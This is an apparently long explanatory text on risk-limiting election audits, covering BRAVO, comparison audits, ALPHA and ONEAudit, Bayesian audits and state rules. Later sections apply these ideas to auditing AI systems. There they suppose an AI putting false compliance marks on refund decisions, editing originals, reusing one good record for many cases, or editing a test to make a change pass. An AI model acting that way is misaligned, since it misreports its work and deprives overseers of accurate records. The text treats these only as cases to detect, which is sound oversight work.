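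If the sampled votes match the reported shares, every 100 ballots multiply the value by about 1.65, so it is just over 20 after 600 ballots, with 330 for Adams and 270 for Baker. If the report is right, the audit also needs about 600 ballots on average. It could end after as few as 32 ballots if all of them are for Adams, or take well over 1,000 with an unlucky sample.

Audits of many real contests need fewer ballots. Lindeman and colleagues applied BRAVO to 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008 and found a median expected sample of 307 ballots per state.

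### Why looking often doesn't raise the risk

It helps to think of the running value as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with $1 and, before each ballot, bets a tenth of it on Adams at even odds. A vote for Adams increases the money by 10 percent and a vote for Baker reduces it by 10 percent, just like the multipliers 1.1 and 0.9. The proof that the risk stays within 5 percent takes four steps:

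1. *No single bet favours the gambler if Adams didn't win.* In a tie, the two multipliers are equally likely and average exactly 1. If Adams really got 48 percent, the average is 0.48 × 1.1 + 0.52 × 0.9 = 0.996, so the gambler loses a little on average.
2. *A series of such bets doesn't favour the gambler either.* Whatever has happened so far, the next bet has no average gain. The gambler's average money therefore never rises above $1, and this remains true if the gambler follows a rule for when to walk away.
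3. *Few gamblers can reach $20.* Imagine 1,000 towns that have each reported a wrong winner, with one gambler in each. Together they start with $1,000, so on average they can't end up with more than $1,000. Everyone who reached $20 and walked away has at least $20, and nobody has less than zero. On average, at most 50 of them can have reached $20.
4. *Reaching $20 is the only way a wrong result gets through.* If the gambler never gets there, the auditors count every ballot and find the real winner. At most 50 wrong results in 1,000 survive, which is 5 percent.

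This is a case of Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If a quantity starts at 1, never becomes negative and never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Because this limit covers the whole sequence of draws, auditors can check the value after each ballot, or stop and resume the next day, without raising the risk above 5 percent. They can also stop sampling at any point and count every ballot, since that can only reduce the chance that a wrong result stands.

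The 5 percent limit applies to the worst case, a tie or near-tie. If Baker actually won by 55 to 45 and the town reported the reverse, the chance that BRAVO would approve Adams is at most 1 in 8,000.

### How the margin sets the work

For a two-candidate contest with margin *m*, the multipliers are 1 + *m* and 1 − *m*. If the margin is half as large, the gambler bets half as much on each ballot and also has half the advantage, so the average profit per ballot is a quarter of what it was. The audit then takes about four times as long. The average number of ballots is roughly:

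*n* ≈ 2 ln(1/α) / *m*²

With a 5 percent risk limit, the top of this fraction is about 6. These are the approximate averages for three risk limits when the reported shares are right:

| Margin | 10% risk limit | 5% risk limit | 1% risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 115 | 150 | 230 |
| 10% | 460 | 600 | 920 |
| 5% | 1,840 | 2,400 | 3,700 |
| 2% | 11,500 | 15,000 | 23,000 |
| 1% | 46,000 | 60,000 | 92,000 |

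For a 4 percent margin and a 5 percent risk limit, the formula gives about 3,750 ballots. VotingWorks, the organisation that Georgia hired for its 2020 hand count, lists 3,769 in the documentation for its audit software. Lowering the risk limit from 5 percent to 1 percent increases the number of ballots by only about half. A close race increases it much more, but audits that also use the scanner's record of each ballot need far fewer ballots in such races.

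The number of ballots auditors must read hardly depends on how many were cast, unless the sample is a large part of the total. Barack Obama won California in 2008 with 61.1 percent of 13.7 million ballots. Lindeman and Stark calculate that auditors could have confirmed his win at a 10 percent risk limit by reading about 97 ballots. About 24 would have come from Los Angeles County, and perhaps one from the 14 smallest counties combined. The 60,000-ballot sample for a 1 percent margin is manageable in a state with 10 million ballots, where it is less than 1 percent of the total, but a town with 10,000 ballots would probably have to count them all.

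Officials usually fetch ballots in large rounds rather than one at a time, so they should plan to draw more than the average number an audit needs. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) reports that a first sample of average size is enough only a little more than half the time. For a 90 percent chance of finishing without drawing again, officials need roughly two to four times as many ballots. In *MINERVA* (2021), Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues calculate that BRAVO would have needed a first round of 18,161 ballots for a 90 percent chance of confirming Michigan's 2020 presidential result. They offer a more efficient test designed for rounds.

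In *PROVIDENCE*, Broadrick, Vora and Zagórski (2023) developed a version that limits the risk even if an adversary sees the earlier samples before choosing the size of the next round. They also warn that small rounds can produce misleading samples. With a true result of 55 to 45, for example, a first round of 50 ballots would show Baker ahead about one time in five. The audit allows for this, but Baker's supporters might treat it as proof that the town reported the wrong winner.

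### When the reported shares are wrong

BRAVO's multipliers come from the shares reported by the machine it is checking, but false totals can't raise the risk above 5 percent. The proof relies on the fact that the gambler's bets have no average gain if the reported winner actually tied or lost, whatever share the machine reported.

They can waste a lot of work, though. Suppose Adams really won with 52 percent, not the reported 55. The gambler is then betting too much for such a small advantage, and the losses outweigh the gains in the long run. The value tends to shrink whenever Adams's true share is below about 52.5 percent, so the town will probably count every ballot even though Adams won. In a more extreme example from Rivest's *ClipAudit* (2017), the machine reports 70 to 30 in a contest with 50,000 ballots, but the true result is 60 to 40. BRAVO would very likely require a full count.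 Rivest's own test ignores the reported shares, so its workload doesn't change when they are wrong, but it needs about 20 percent more ballots than BRAVO when they are accurate.

Lindeman and Stark suggest betting as if the winner's share were slightly lower than reported, for example 59 percent instead of 60. This protects against small errors in the totals, but it lengthens the audit when the totals are correct. For a reported share of 52 percent and a 10 percent risk limit, subtracting one percentage point raises the expected sample from about 2,900 ballots to 3,860.

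Stark's *ALPHA* (2022), short for "Audit that Learns from Previously Hand-Audited Ballots", has a better solution, which is to update the estimated vote share as the audit goes along. The auditors might start with the reported 55 percent and give it as much weight as 200 ballots. If the first 2,000 ballots are 52 percent for Adams, the combined estimate is 52.3 percent, and the multipliers for the next ballot become about 1.045 and 0.955. The bets are now small enough for the value to grow, so the audit can recover from the wrong report.

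The proof still works because each new bet is fair in a tie, given everything that came before. The auditors have to fix in advance the rule for adjusting the bets, and set each bet before they see the ballot it applies to. If they could choose the multipliers afterwards, they could make the value grow whatever the ballots showed.

### Turning other outcomes into averages

So far the contest has had two candidates and one winner. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) extended the approach to many other kinds of election. The method, called SHANGRLA after the title's initials, turns an outcome into one or more statements that the average of a list of numbers is greater than one half.

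In a comparison of Adams and Baker, each vote for Adams scores 1, each vote for Baker scores 0, and any other ballot scores ½. If 10,000 ballots contain 5,200 votes for Adams, 4,300 for Baker and 500 blanks, the average score is (5,200 + 250)/10,000 = 0.545. The average is above ½ exactly when Adams has more votes than Baker. Stark calls a scoring rule like this an assorter.

Other outcomes need different scores. If a proposal needs more than two thirds of the valid votes, each "yes" scores 0.75, each "no" scores 0 and each invalid ballot scores ½. If exactly two thirds of the valid votes are "yes", the average score is ½, so the average exceeds ½ only if the proposal passed. An auditor can test a required compliance rate for an AI-run process in the same way.

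ALPHA can then test any of these statements. For each ballot, the auditors multiply the running value by:

1 + λ(*x* − μ)

Here *x* is the ballot's score, μ is the average score of the ballots still in the pile if the overall average is exactly ½, and λ sets the size of the bet. With μ = ½ and λ = 0.2, a score of 1 gives 1.1 and a score of 0 gives 0.9, the same values BRAVO uses for the 55 to 45 contest.

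BRAVO assumes that auditors put each ballot back before drawing the next, so they might draw the same one twice. ALPHA also works if they set each ballot aside after reading it. Suppose a club has 100 ballots, and the first ten drawn include eight for Adams and two for Baker. If the contest is a tie, the other 90 ballots must contain 42 votes for Adams, so μ falls from 0.5 to 42/90, or about 0.467. The next vote for Adams then counts for slightly more, because it would be less likely in a tie.

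Auditors have to confirm more statements when a contest has more candidates. If Adams ran against Baker and Clark, they have to confirm that Adams beat Baker and that Adams beat Clark. If seven candidates compete for three seats, they have to confirm that each of the three reported winners beat each of the four losers, which makes 12 statements.

Researchers who test many things at once usually have to use a stricter limit for each. If a laboratory tests 20 useless drugs separately at the 5 percent level, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will seem to work. An audit doesn't have this problem because it stops only after confirming every statement. If Adams really lost to Clark, the statement that Adams beat Clark has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, and the audit can't approve Adams unless that statement passes. If several statements are false, they would all have to pass,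 which can't be more likely than any particular one passing. The auditors can therefore test each statement at 5 percent and keep a 5 percent risk limit for the whole contest.

The work an audit requires depends on how many ballots it must check. *RAIRE* (2019), a paper on auditing ranked-choice elections, explains that the expected sample size under BRAVO is the size needed for the pair of candidates that is hardest to audit. If Adams beat Clark easily and Baker narrowly, the audit can't finish until it has confirmed both wins.

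Ranked-choice elections add another difficulty, because the audit may rely on statements that are sufficient to prove who won but not necessary. For example, if Adams has more first choices than there are ballots that mention Clark, Clark can't have beaten Adams. But Adams might still have won without meeting that condition. If the audit tests such a statement and it is false, the audit will probably lead to a full hand count even though the reported winner is right.

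### Choosing which outcome to confirm

Some outcomes of the same election take far more work to confirm than others. Blom, Budurushi and colleagues (2021), in *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections*, simulated audits for the German state of Hesse, where parties win seats in proportion to their votes. The audits needed a reasonable number of ballots to confirm the whole seats each party earned, but generally needed very large samples to confirm who got the leftover seats. Those seats depend on fractions of a seat, and the margins were tiny.

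In a parliamentary election, people may mainly want to know whether the right party will govern. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic, 2026) shows how to check this directly, using India's 2014 election. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) won 282 of 543 seats in that election and needed 272 for a majority. The null hypothesis is that the party truly won fewer than 272 of those 282 seats, which would mean that at least 11 of its reported wins were false.

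To reject this, the auditors have to rule out every possible group of 11 false wins. They keep a running value for each seat and multiply the 11 lowest values together. This is like a gambler taking the money left from one seat and betting it on the next. If all 11 wins are false, none of the bets makes money on average, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5 percent. If the product of the 11 lowest values reaches 20, so does the product for any other group of 11, and the majority is confirmed.

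This takes much less evidence per seat. To confirm a single seat on its own, the auditors need a value of 20. They can confirm the majority if the 11 weakest seats each reach about 1.32, because the product of 11 such values is more than 20.

In the simulations, confirming all 282 seats took about 250 million ballots, while most of the methods for confirming the majority took a few hundred thousand. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because the auditors confirming all 282 seats keep drawing ballots in every seat until they have confirmed the closest one. They could read far fewer ballots by stopping in each seat as soon as they had confirmed it. But the closest seats would still need complete or nearly complete counts, which an audit of the majority can avoid.

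The method can also confirm a majority when a few reported wins are false, since the BJP could have lost up to ten of its 282 seats and still governed. Auditors then need to avoid spending all their time on seats the party didn't win. One method always concentrated on the weakest seats, and its sample grew from about 400,000 ballots to 3.8 million when five wins were false. Methods that skipped seats where the ballots pointed to a false win did much better.

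Confirming the majority doesn't protect a candidate who actually won one of those five seats. Freestone and colleagues suggest auditing every seat at the same time, so that officials can announce the majority early and still check the individual winners. Their method doesn't work if parties negotiate a coalition after the election, because nobody knows during the audit which majority to test.

Similarly, a company that uses AI agents to settle refunds in 50 regions can set a standard for all its refunds together or for each region. The overall standard is much easier to check, but the company could meet it while treating customers in one region badly. It has to choose before drawing the sample. Otherwise it could pick whichever standard the agents seemed to have met.

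### What the risk limit means

The guarantee depends on trustworthy paper, accurate reading, a complete list and an unpredictable draw, as earlier sections described. It also depends on people carrying out the full hand count if the value never reaches the stopping point. If the law let officials stop after 2,000 ballots and accept the reported winner anyway, nearly every wrong result would go uncorrected, whatever the risk limit.

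Lindeman and Stark warn that people sometimes mistake the risk limit for the chance that the final result is wrong. That chance is far below the limit if wrong results are rare, but it can also be far above it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 reported winners in a corrupt country are wrong, and officials audit every contest at a 5 percent limit. On average, up to 45 wrong results could get through, alongside 100 right ones, so as many as 31 percent of the approved results could be wrong even though the audits met their limit. The chance that an approved winner is wrong also depends on how common wrong results were before the audit, which the audit doesn't measure.

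When the running value reaches 20, the sample is 20 times as likely under the reported shares as under a tie, but this doesn't make the odds 20 to 1 that Adams won. A value that stays low isn't evidence that Adams lost. The race may be close, the reported share may be too high, or the auditors may have drawn an unusual sample.

### A probability for this particular winner

Many people want to know the chance that this particular winner is wrong. Rivest (2018), in *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended*, describes a type of audit that estimates it. The audit is called Bayesian because it starts with assumptions about which results are likely, known as a prior, and updates them as auditors examine ballots.

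After each sample, a computer uses the prior and the votes read so far to generate many plausible versions of the unread ballots. It adds each version to the sample and works out who would win. If Adams loses in 3 percent of the versions, the estimated chance that the reported result is wrong is 3 percent. The auditors stop when this estimate falls below a limit such as 5 percent, and otherwise draw more ballots.

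The method works with any voting rule because the computer only has to find the winner from a set of ballots. Nobody has to devise a list of statements to test, which can be hard for complicated elections. The method can also combine counties that use different equipment.

A Bayesian audit can also finish sooner. For the sample of 60 votes for Adams and 40 for Baker in a large contest, a prior that treats every possible share for Adams as equally likely gives an estimated chance of about 2 percent that Adams lost. A Bayesian auditor with a 5 percent limit could stop there, while BRAVO would continue because its running value is still 4.5.

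But the Bayesian limit applies only to the average risk across all the results that the prior allows. With this prior, most of the results in which Adams did not win are clear losses, which are easy to catch. If the contest is actually a tie, though, auditors who check after every ballot will wrongly approve Adams more than 5 percent of the time. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) explains that BRAVO limits the worst-case risk automatically, while a Bayesian audit generally needs a specially adjusted stopping point to do the same.

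Morin, McClearn and colleagues describe a family of audits, including BRAVO, that are both Bayesian and risk-limiting. Suppose the prior gives a 50 percent chance each to a tie and to the reported 55 to 45 result. When BRAVO's running value reaches 20, the estimated chance of a tie is 1/21, or just under 5 percent. Other results are possible, but this prior is useful because it puts all the weight for a wrong outcome on a tie, which is the hardest one to detect.

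Rivest considers both kinds of audit useful. The worst-case guarantee has an advantage in a public election because it doesn't require Baker's supporters to agree with anyone about how likely Adams was to win before the audit began. A Bayesian audit can give them the same guarantee if its stopping point is suitably adjusted.

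## Using the machine's own claims to check less

At a 5 percent risk limit, a ballot-polling audit of a race with a 1 percent margin requires checking about 60,000 ballots. If the scanner has recorded how it read each ballot, and auditors can match each record to its ballot, about 620 are enough. This works even if the auditors don't trust the records, as long as the records are specific enough for a person to catch a false one.

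### How a comparison audit works

Suppose a town with 10,000 ballots reports that Adams beat Baker by 5,050 votes to 4,950. A comparison audit then has five steps:

1. Officials export a cast vote record for every ballot and fix the whole set before anyone rolls the dice. Each record carries the ballot's number or its position in a box.
2. Auditors check that the records add up to the reported result, with 5,050 votes for Adams and 4,950 for Baker. If they don't, Lindeman and Stark say that the audit can't proceed, because the town's own figures are inconsistent.
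3. Auditors draw ballots at random, and people read them.
4. They compare each ballot with its record and score any mismatch by how far it changed Adams's lead.
5. They stop once the scores give strong enough evidence for Adams, and otherwise go on to a full hand count.

If the record shows a vote for Adams but the paper shows one for Baker, the record overstates Adams's lead by two votes, because correcting it takes a vote from Adams and gives one to Baker. If the scanner missed a faint mark for Baker, the overstatement is one vote. Errors that hurt Adams are understatements. Lindeman and Stark expect occasional one-vote errors on hand-marked ballots, since people make odd marks, but a properly working scanner should almost never give one candidate's vote to another.

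### Why the sample is so small

If Adams actually tied or lost, the town's records must overstate the lead by at least 100 votes. Each false record can overstate it by at most two votes, so at least 50 of the 10,000 records must be false. In general, the share of false records must be at least half the margin *m*. The chance that *n* random draws miss every false record is at most (1 − *m*/2)^*n*. For a 1 percent margin, that chance falls below 5 percent after 598 draws.

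If the margin is half as large, half as many false records can change the winner, and auditors have to draw about twice as many ballots to find one. In ballot polling they would have to draw four times as many. The approximate sample sizes for the two methods differ only in the power of the margin:

- Ballot polling: 2 ln(1/α) / *m*²
- Ballot comparison: 2 ln(1/α) / *m*

The difference comes from how each method treats a vote for Baker. In ballot polling, every Baker ballot is evidence against Adams, so in a close race the votes for the two candidates mostly cancel out. In a comparison audit, a Baker ballot that the scanner recorded correctly supports the reported result as much as a correctly recorded Adams ballot does.

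Auditors also need a rule for the mismatches they find. *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, a set of course notes that follows a method Stark published in 2010, gives one. Leaving out the credit for understatements, auditors can stop when:

(1 − *m*/(2γ))^*n* ÷ [(1 − 1/(2γ))^*o*₁ × (1 − 1/γ)^*o*₂] ≤ α

Here *o*₁ and *o*₂ are the numbers of one-vote and two-vote overstatements in the sample, and γ is a number slightly above 1, set in advance. If γ were exactly 1, a single two-vote overstatement would make the last term zero, and the audit could never stop before a full hand count. The notes use 1.03905, which raises the sample at a 1 percent margin from 598 ballots to 622. With that value, a one-vote overstatement roughly doubles the left side of the rule, and a two-vote overstatement multiplies it by about 27. At a 5 percent risk limit, the rule gives these numbers:

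| Margin | Ballots if all records match | Added by a one-vote overstatement | Added by a two-vote overstatement | Ballot polling, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 6 | 32 | 150 |
| 10% | 61 | 13 | 67 | 600 |
| 5% | 124 | 27 | 135 | 2,400 |
| 2% | 310 | 68 | 339 | 15,000 |
| 1% | 622 | 136 | 680 | 60,000 |

An understatement shortens the audit, but by less than an overstatement of the same size lengthens it. At a 1 percent margin, a one-vote understatement reduces the sample by about 81 ballots.

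The workload is also easier to predict if the records are accurate. A comparison audit with no mismatches always requires the sample size in the table, whereas *rlacalc*, an online sample-size calculator, can give only averages for ballot polling.

The rule can be too strict when two-vote errors are more common than expected. Suppose the margin is 1 percent and two records in every 1,000 have a two-vote overstatement. Correcting them all would still leave Adams ahead by 0.6 percent. But every 1,000 ballots drawn would add about 1,360 to the number required, so the audit would end in a full hand count. Setting γ at 1.2 would let it finish after about 5,000 ballots, but would raise the sample needed when there are no errors from 622 to 718.

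Merced County, California, used a comparison audit in November 2011 even though its voting system couldn't report how it had read individual ballots. Lindeman and Stark describe how the county made images of all 7,120 ballots and a doctoral student, Kai Wang, wrote software to read them. Wang's totals differed slightly from the official ones but gave the same winners, so either both counts were right about who won or both were wrong. The county posted Wang's records online, and the four people present each chose two digits of the seed for the random selection of ballots. They compared 198 ballots with the records and found no mismatches. The audit confirmed, at a 10 percent risk limit, the election of a mayor who had won by fewer than 200 votes. Ballot polling would have taken several thousand draws.

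### What a cheat gains from false records

Auditors can use a suspect machine's own records to shorten its audit without having to trust them. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2024) point out in *Adaptive Risk-Limiting Comparison Audits* that the risk limit has to hold for every possible set of records, including one designed to deceive the auditors.

Suppose Baker won the town by a couple of votes, but someone who controls the software wants Adams to win. If the software reports a 1 percent lead for Adams, about 50 records must be false, and the auditors will draw 622 ballots. Reporting a 10 percent lead would cut the sample to 61 ballots, but about 500 records would have to be false, so each ballot drawn would be more likely to expose the fraud. In both cases, the sample has about a 4.4 percent chance of missing every false record, and no reported lead would raise the cheat's chance of success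 above 5 percent.

Besides safe ballots and an unpredictable draw, this argument requires auditors to compare each ballot with the right record.

### When auditors can't match a ballot to its record

Matching is hard because voters have a right to secrecy. A scanner at a polling place drops ballots into a bin in jumbled order and exports its records in random order, so that nobody can work out who cast which ballot. Some scanners print a random number on each ballot as the voter casts it, but people have to look through half the batch on average to find a particular number, as Fuller and colleagues note in their 2026 paper.

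Scanners at a central office can keep ballots in order, so that the 142nd record belongs to the 142nd ballot in the box. Colorado has used this method successfully, with a small but noticeable rate of ordering errors. If one ballot is out of place, auditors may compare a Baker ballot with an Adams record and count a two-vote overstatement, although the scanner made no mistake. At a 1 percent margin, that overstatement would add 680 ballots to the audit. The auditors can't solve this by looking for a record that fits the ballot, because among thousands of records they would always find one.

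When a record has no ballot, auditors can apply the worst-case rule of Bañuelos and Stark and score a two-vote overstatement. This is safe, but it requires checking many more ballots if many are affected. In *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program*, Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues (2018) expected 98.2 percent of Colorado's active voters to live in counties with matched records by June 2018. One option for the other counties was to score every ballot drawn there as a two-vote overstatement. If 1.8 percent of ballots came from those counties, then at a 10 percent margin every 100 draws would add about 120 ballots to the number required, so the sample would never reach the required size. Lindeman and colleagues call this option crude and recommend ballot polling in those counties, combined with comparison everywhere else.

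Repeated ballot numbers are a subtler problem. Say Baker won the town by 5,050 to 4,950. A cheat prints the same number on 101 Baker ballots and gives them a single, correct record. That frees 100 records, which the cheat fills in as votes for Adams, with numbers that appear on no ballot. The records now add up to a win for Adams, but any ballot the auditors pick will match the record with its number. They can catch this by drawing from the list of records instead, since about one draw in 100 will point to a ballot that doesn't exist.

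If auditors draw their sample from the records, they have to search for particular ballots. To avoid this, Fuller and colleagues propose drawing the ballots first and also testing the sample for repeated numbers. That test needs a larger sample in a larger election, but they calculate that for Connecticut, at a 1 percent margin, the method would still need 55 percent fewer ballots than the best ballot-polling methods.

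### Publishing the records without exposing voters

If officials publish the record of every ballot, anyone can add up the votes. But a complete record of a ballot can reveal who cast it. *SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a ballot from Tulsa, Oklahoma, with 18 contests, which voters could fill in more than 688 million ways. Someone buying votes could tell a voter to choose Adams for mayor and a particular combination in the other 17 contests. If that combination appears in the published records, the buyer knows the voter complied.

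Benaloh and colleagues would split each record into one entry per contest and publish each contest's entries as a shuffled list. The public can still count the votes for mayor but can't link a vote for mayor to the same person's vote for sheriff. Each entry carries a cryptographic commitment to the ballot number instead of the number itself. When auditors draw a ballot, officials open the commitments for its entries, and observers check that the votes match the paper.

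The auditors apply the worst-case rule to missing entries as well as missing ballots. The method protects only ballots that nobody draws, so a full hand count could still expose every ballot to observers.

### Who pays for the records

An audit with a small sample can still take a lot of work, because officials may first have to scan all the ballots again to make records they can match to individual ballots. Fuller and colleagues (2024) report that preparation took about six times as long as the audit in Rhode Island's pilot, and that making the records took 99 percent of the time in Connecticut's. They propose making records only for the batches that contain drawn ballots. The new records must agree with the totals the town had already reported for each batch. With a 1 percent margin and a 5 percent risk limit, Florida would then need records for about 22 percent of its ballots, but Connecticut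 would still need them for 78 percent.

### Comparing whole batches

Many voting systems report totals for each precinct or box but don't provide records that people can match to individual ballots. Auditors of these systems can draw precincts or boxes at random, count every ballot in them by hand, and compare the counts with the reported totals.

Comparing ballots in batches takes far more reading than comparing them one at a time. *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* (Stark, 2023) gives the example of a contest with 20,000 ballots, a 5 percent margin and a 5 percent risk limit. Ballot comparison would take about 125 ballots if every ballot had its own record, and ballot polling would take about 2,300. But half the ballots are in ten precincts of 1,000 each that have only a total for each precinct. If auditors compare those precincts as batches, they can expect to read between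 5,300 and 7,250 ballots, depending on how one-sided the precincts are.

A precinct's total doesn't show which candidate any particular ballot was counted for, so people can check the total only by reading all 1,000 of the precinct's ballots. They also have to check several precincts, because errors in just one could change the winner. In Stark's example, switching 500 ballots in a single precinct would erase the 1,000-vote margin.

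Some audit laws reduced the work by assuming that no more than 20 percent of the votes in a precinct could be wrong. Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009), in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*, reject this assumption, partly because a voting system in Humboldt County had silently dropped all 197 ballots in one batch. They ran four batch comparison audits in 2008, which they believed to be the first risk-limiting audits. In Santa Cruz County, people counted 7,105 of the 26,655 ballots in a race for county supervisor, even with a lenient risk limit of 25 percent. If each ballot could have been compared with its own machine record, and every ballot drawn had matched, 35 ballots would have been enough.

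Stark's method, ONEAudit, avoids counting whole batches. If a precinct reports 900 votes for Adams and 100 for Baker, Adams's average lead per ballot is 0.8 votes, so the auditors give every ballot in the precinct an invented record of 0.8. That record understates the lead by 0.2 for an Adams ballot, which is worth 1, and overstates it by 1.8 for a Baker ballot, which is worth −1. If the precinct's total is right, the 900 understatements cancel the 100 overstatements. The risk limit still holds because the winner depends only on the sum of the errors, and any records with the same totals give the same sum.

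ONEAudit works best in lopsided precincts, where the average is close to what most ballots show. In Stark's example, it would take about 800 ballots if the precincts split 90 to 10, and about 170 if they split 99 to 1. Georgia audited statewide races by comparing batches in 2022 and 2026. In the 2022 audit, which covered the race for secretary of state, people counted more than 231,000 ballot sheets. Stark estimates that ONEAudit would have needed about 1,300.

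### Asking only whether record and ballot agree

Scoring overstatements is easy with two candidates but can be very difficult under other voting rules. In a single transferable vote election, voters rank candidates for several seats, and one changed ballot can alter the order in which candidates are eliminated. Ek, Blom and colleagues (2026) test a simpler method in *Doing More With Less*. Mathematicians work out a minimum number of records that would have to be wrong to change the winners, and auditors test whether the number of mismatches is below it, regardless of which candidate each mismatch helped.

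In one Glasgow ward, 11 candidates competed for four seats and 8,869 people voted. At least 161 records would have had to be wrong to change who was elected. In simulations, the audit checked an average of 168 ballots when there were no mismatches and 349 when there were three per 1,000. Ek and colleagues believe this is the first efficient risk-limiting audit for such an election with more than two seats.

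The method treats every mismatch as the worst kind. In an ordinary race with 50,000 ballots and a 2 percent margin, the simulated audits checked 312 ballots when there were no mismatches and 1,109 when there were three per 1,000. With ten per 1,000, they checked 47,144, nearly a full hand count. Those errors might all have taken votes away from Adams, and an ordinary comparison audit would then have counted them as further evidence that Adams won. The simpler method is easier to explain to voters, but it suits elections with accurate scanners or with rules that nobody knows how to audit another way.

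### A claim about every case

A company might report only that 97 percent of last month's 10,000 refund decisions followed its policy, much as a town might report only its vote totals. Auditors can estimate the percentage themselves by reading a random sample of cases. If the AI that produced the report also marks each decision as following or breaking the policy, the auditors can check those marks against the customers' original messages.

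The marks first have to add up, with 9,700 decisions that followed the policy and 300 that broke it. The company's standard is 95 percent, which allows 500 failures. If the company missed the standard, more than 200 of the 9,700 favourable marks must be false, or 2 percent of all decisions. In an election, 2 percent of records would have to be false to overturn a 4 percent margin, so the same formula applies. With a 5 percent risk limit and a standard of 95 percent, it gives these sample sizes if every mark checked is right. The last column is for a test that, like ballot polling, uses only the sampled cases:

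| Reported compliance | Cases to read if each has a mark | Cases to read with only a total |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 155 | about 610 |
| 96% | 310 | about 2,700 |
| 95.5% | 622 | nearly all 10,000 |

The saving depends on the AI recognising most of its own failures. If it marks all 10,000 decisions as correct when 300 were not, the auditors will keep finding false marks and will have to read roughly as many cases as if the AI had reported only a total. An AI can easily recognise some failures afterwards, such as a refund paid on a complaint that arrived on day 31. Others come from misreading the policy, and an AI reviewer that misreads it the same way will mark them as correct.

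False marks don't help an AI system hide a month of poor compliance. Suppose only 94 percent of decisions followed the policy. To report 97 percent, the system must put false marks on at least 300 decisions, and a random sample of 155 would miss all of them less than 1 percent of the time. Reporting 99 percent would reduce the sample to 77 but require at least 500 false marks, and the sample would miss all of them about 2 percent of the time. At a reported 97 percent, each false mark found also adds about 169 cases to the audit.

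As in an election, this works only if the company finalizes the marks before a random draw and keeps the originals where the AI can't edit them. Every mark must also have the case number from the company's own list of requests. Otherwise the AI could attach one good record to many cases, just as someone could cheat in an election audit by repeating ballot numbers.

The company can produce records more easily than election offices can. Connecticut had to process its ballots again to make them, while an AI system can record a claim each time it makes a decision. The main work left is for people to read the originals.

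### What the claim should contain

A useful claim states a fact, its source and what follows from it. A statement that an insurance case was "handled according to policy" is too vague for an auditor to test without redoing the whole case. The AI could instead state that it refused insurance claim 4,182 because the damage happened on March 3, according to page two of the claimant's form, and the cover ended on March 2. An auditor can check both dates in a minute or two. The auditor should still look through the rest of the file, since the system might have cited a true fact and ignored a more important one.

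In bookkeeping, each entry is already a claim that the company owed a certain supplier a certain amount on a certain date. Auditors can compare it with an invoice they get from the supplier. Hall and colleagues point out that in financial audits, as in election audits, most errors are zero or small but a few can be very large. Financial auditors therefore often sample entries in proportion to their dollar value, so that a $400,000 invoice is 10,000 times as likely to be drawn as a $40 one. This method is good for finding inflated amounts, but it can't find a debt that the AI never entered, so auditors also need the suppliers' own lists of unpaid invoices.

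An AI agent that changes software could claim that a particular test failed before its change and passes afterwards, and that it didn't edit the test. Someone can rerun the test on both versions, using a computer the agent doesn't control. The claim that a change "improves reliability" gives a reviewer much less to check. With either claim, a person still has to judge whether the test covers what users need.

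### Work that doesn't divide into items

Auditors can check an election one ballot at a time because its outcome is a sum. Each ballot adds at most one vote to a candidate's total, whatever the other ballots show, and a few errors won't change the winner if the lead is large enough.

Software often isn't like that. One change might store prices in dollars while another reads them as cents. Both could pass their own tests, and a reviewer who sampled only one might find nothing wrong, but customers would pay a hundredth of the price. Testing the whole program is a better check. A single security flaw may also be enough to let an intruder in, and a random sample of changes would probably miss it, just as a sample of Claude's web requests would probably have missed the false police tip.

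Summaries are difficult for a different reason. An AI system could summarise a patient's file in 20 sentences, each of which matches a page, and leave out a dangerous allergy. Checking the sentences would not reveal the omission. A hospital could have the system label each page of the file according to whether it contains anything a doctor must know, which would turn the omission into a false claim about a particular page. But if the danger appears only when a doctor combines a test result on page 3 with a prescription on page 40, both pages could pass the check and the summary could still be unsafe.

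## When the sample does not confirm the result

When the sampled ballots don't give strong enough evidence for the reported winner, officials draw more ballots or do a full hand count. States have different rules for that step and for whether officials have to accept its result.

### Why the last step has to be binding

Suppose a town with 10,000 ballots reports that Adams beat Baker by 55 percent to 45, but Baker won by 52 to 48. BRAVO's running value, which must reach 20 to confirm Adams, will typically have fallen to about 0.004 after 600 ballots. Drawing another 600 would probably lower it further, so officials might as well start the full count.

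The count helps Baker only if it has legal force. Call the risk limit α, and let *c* be the chance that officials finish the full count and let it decide the winner. If the reported winner is wrong, the chance that the error stands can be as high as:

α + (1 − α)(1 − *c*)

If the full hand count always decides the winner, a 5 percent risk limit means that the maximum chance of a wrong reported outcome standing is 5 percent. If officials would follow the count only four times in five, that chance rises to 24 percent, and lowering the risk limit to 1 percent would reduce it only to 21 percent. If they would never follow the count, the chance is 100 percent.

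The full hand count also has to be accurate. In February 2026, volunteers from both parties and election staff in Tarrant County, Texas, finished hand-counting about 95,000 ballots from a state senate runoff. KERA News (2026) reported that the only errors they found were made during the hand count. Tarrant County (2026) reported that all the hand counts eventually matched the electronic results. In a very close race, people would have to find and fix such errors before their count could replace the machine's.

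### What the law requires in three states

Georgia, Texas and Colorado all ran risk-limiting audits after the election of November 3, 2026, but their rules differ.

| State | When the audit takes place | If the sample does not confirm the result |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Before certification | The audit continues until it meets the risk limit, but the law doesn't say whether a hand count is binding |
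| Texas | By a deadline that the secretary of state sets, which may fall after certification | Officials can examine more ballots or order a full hand recount, but the audit law doesn't say how to resolve discrepancies or whether the audit is binding |
| Colorado | Before county boards approve the final tally | The state can order more rounds or a full recount |

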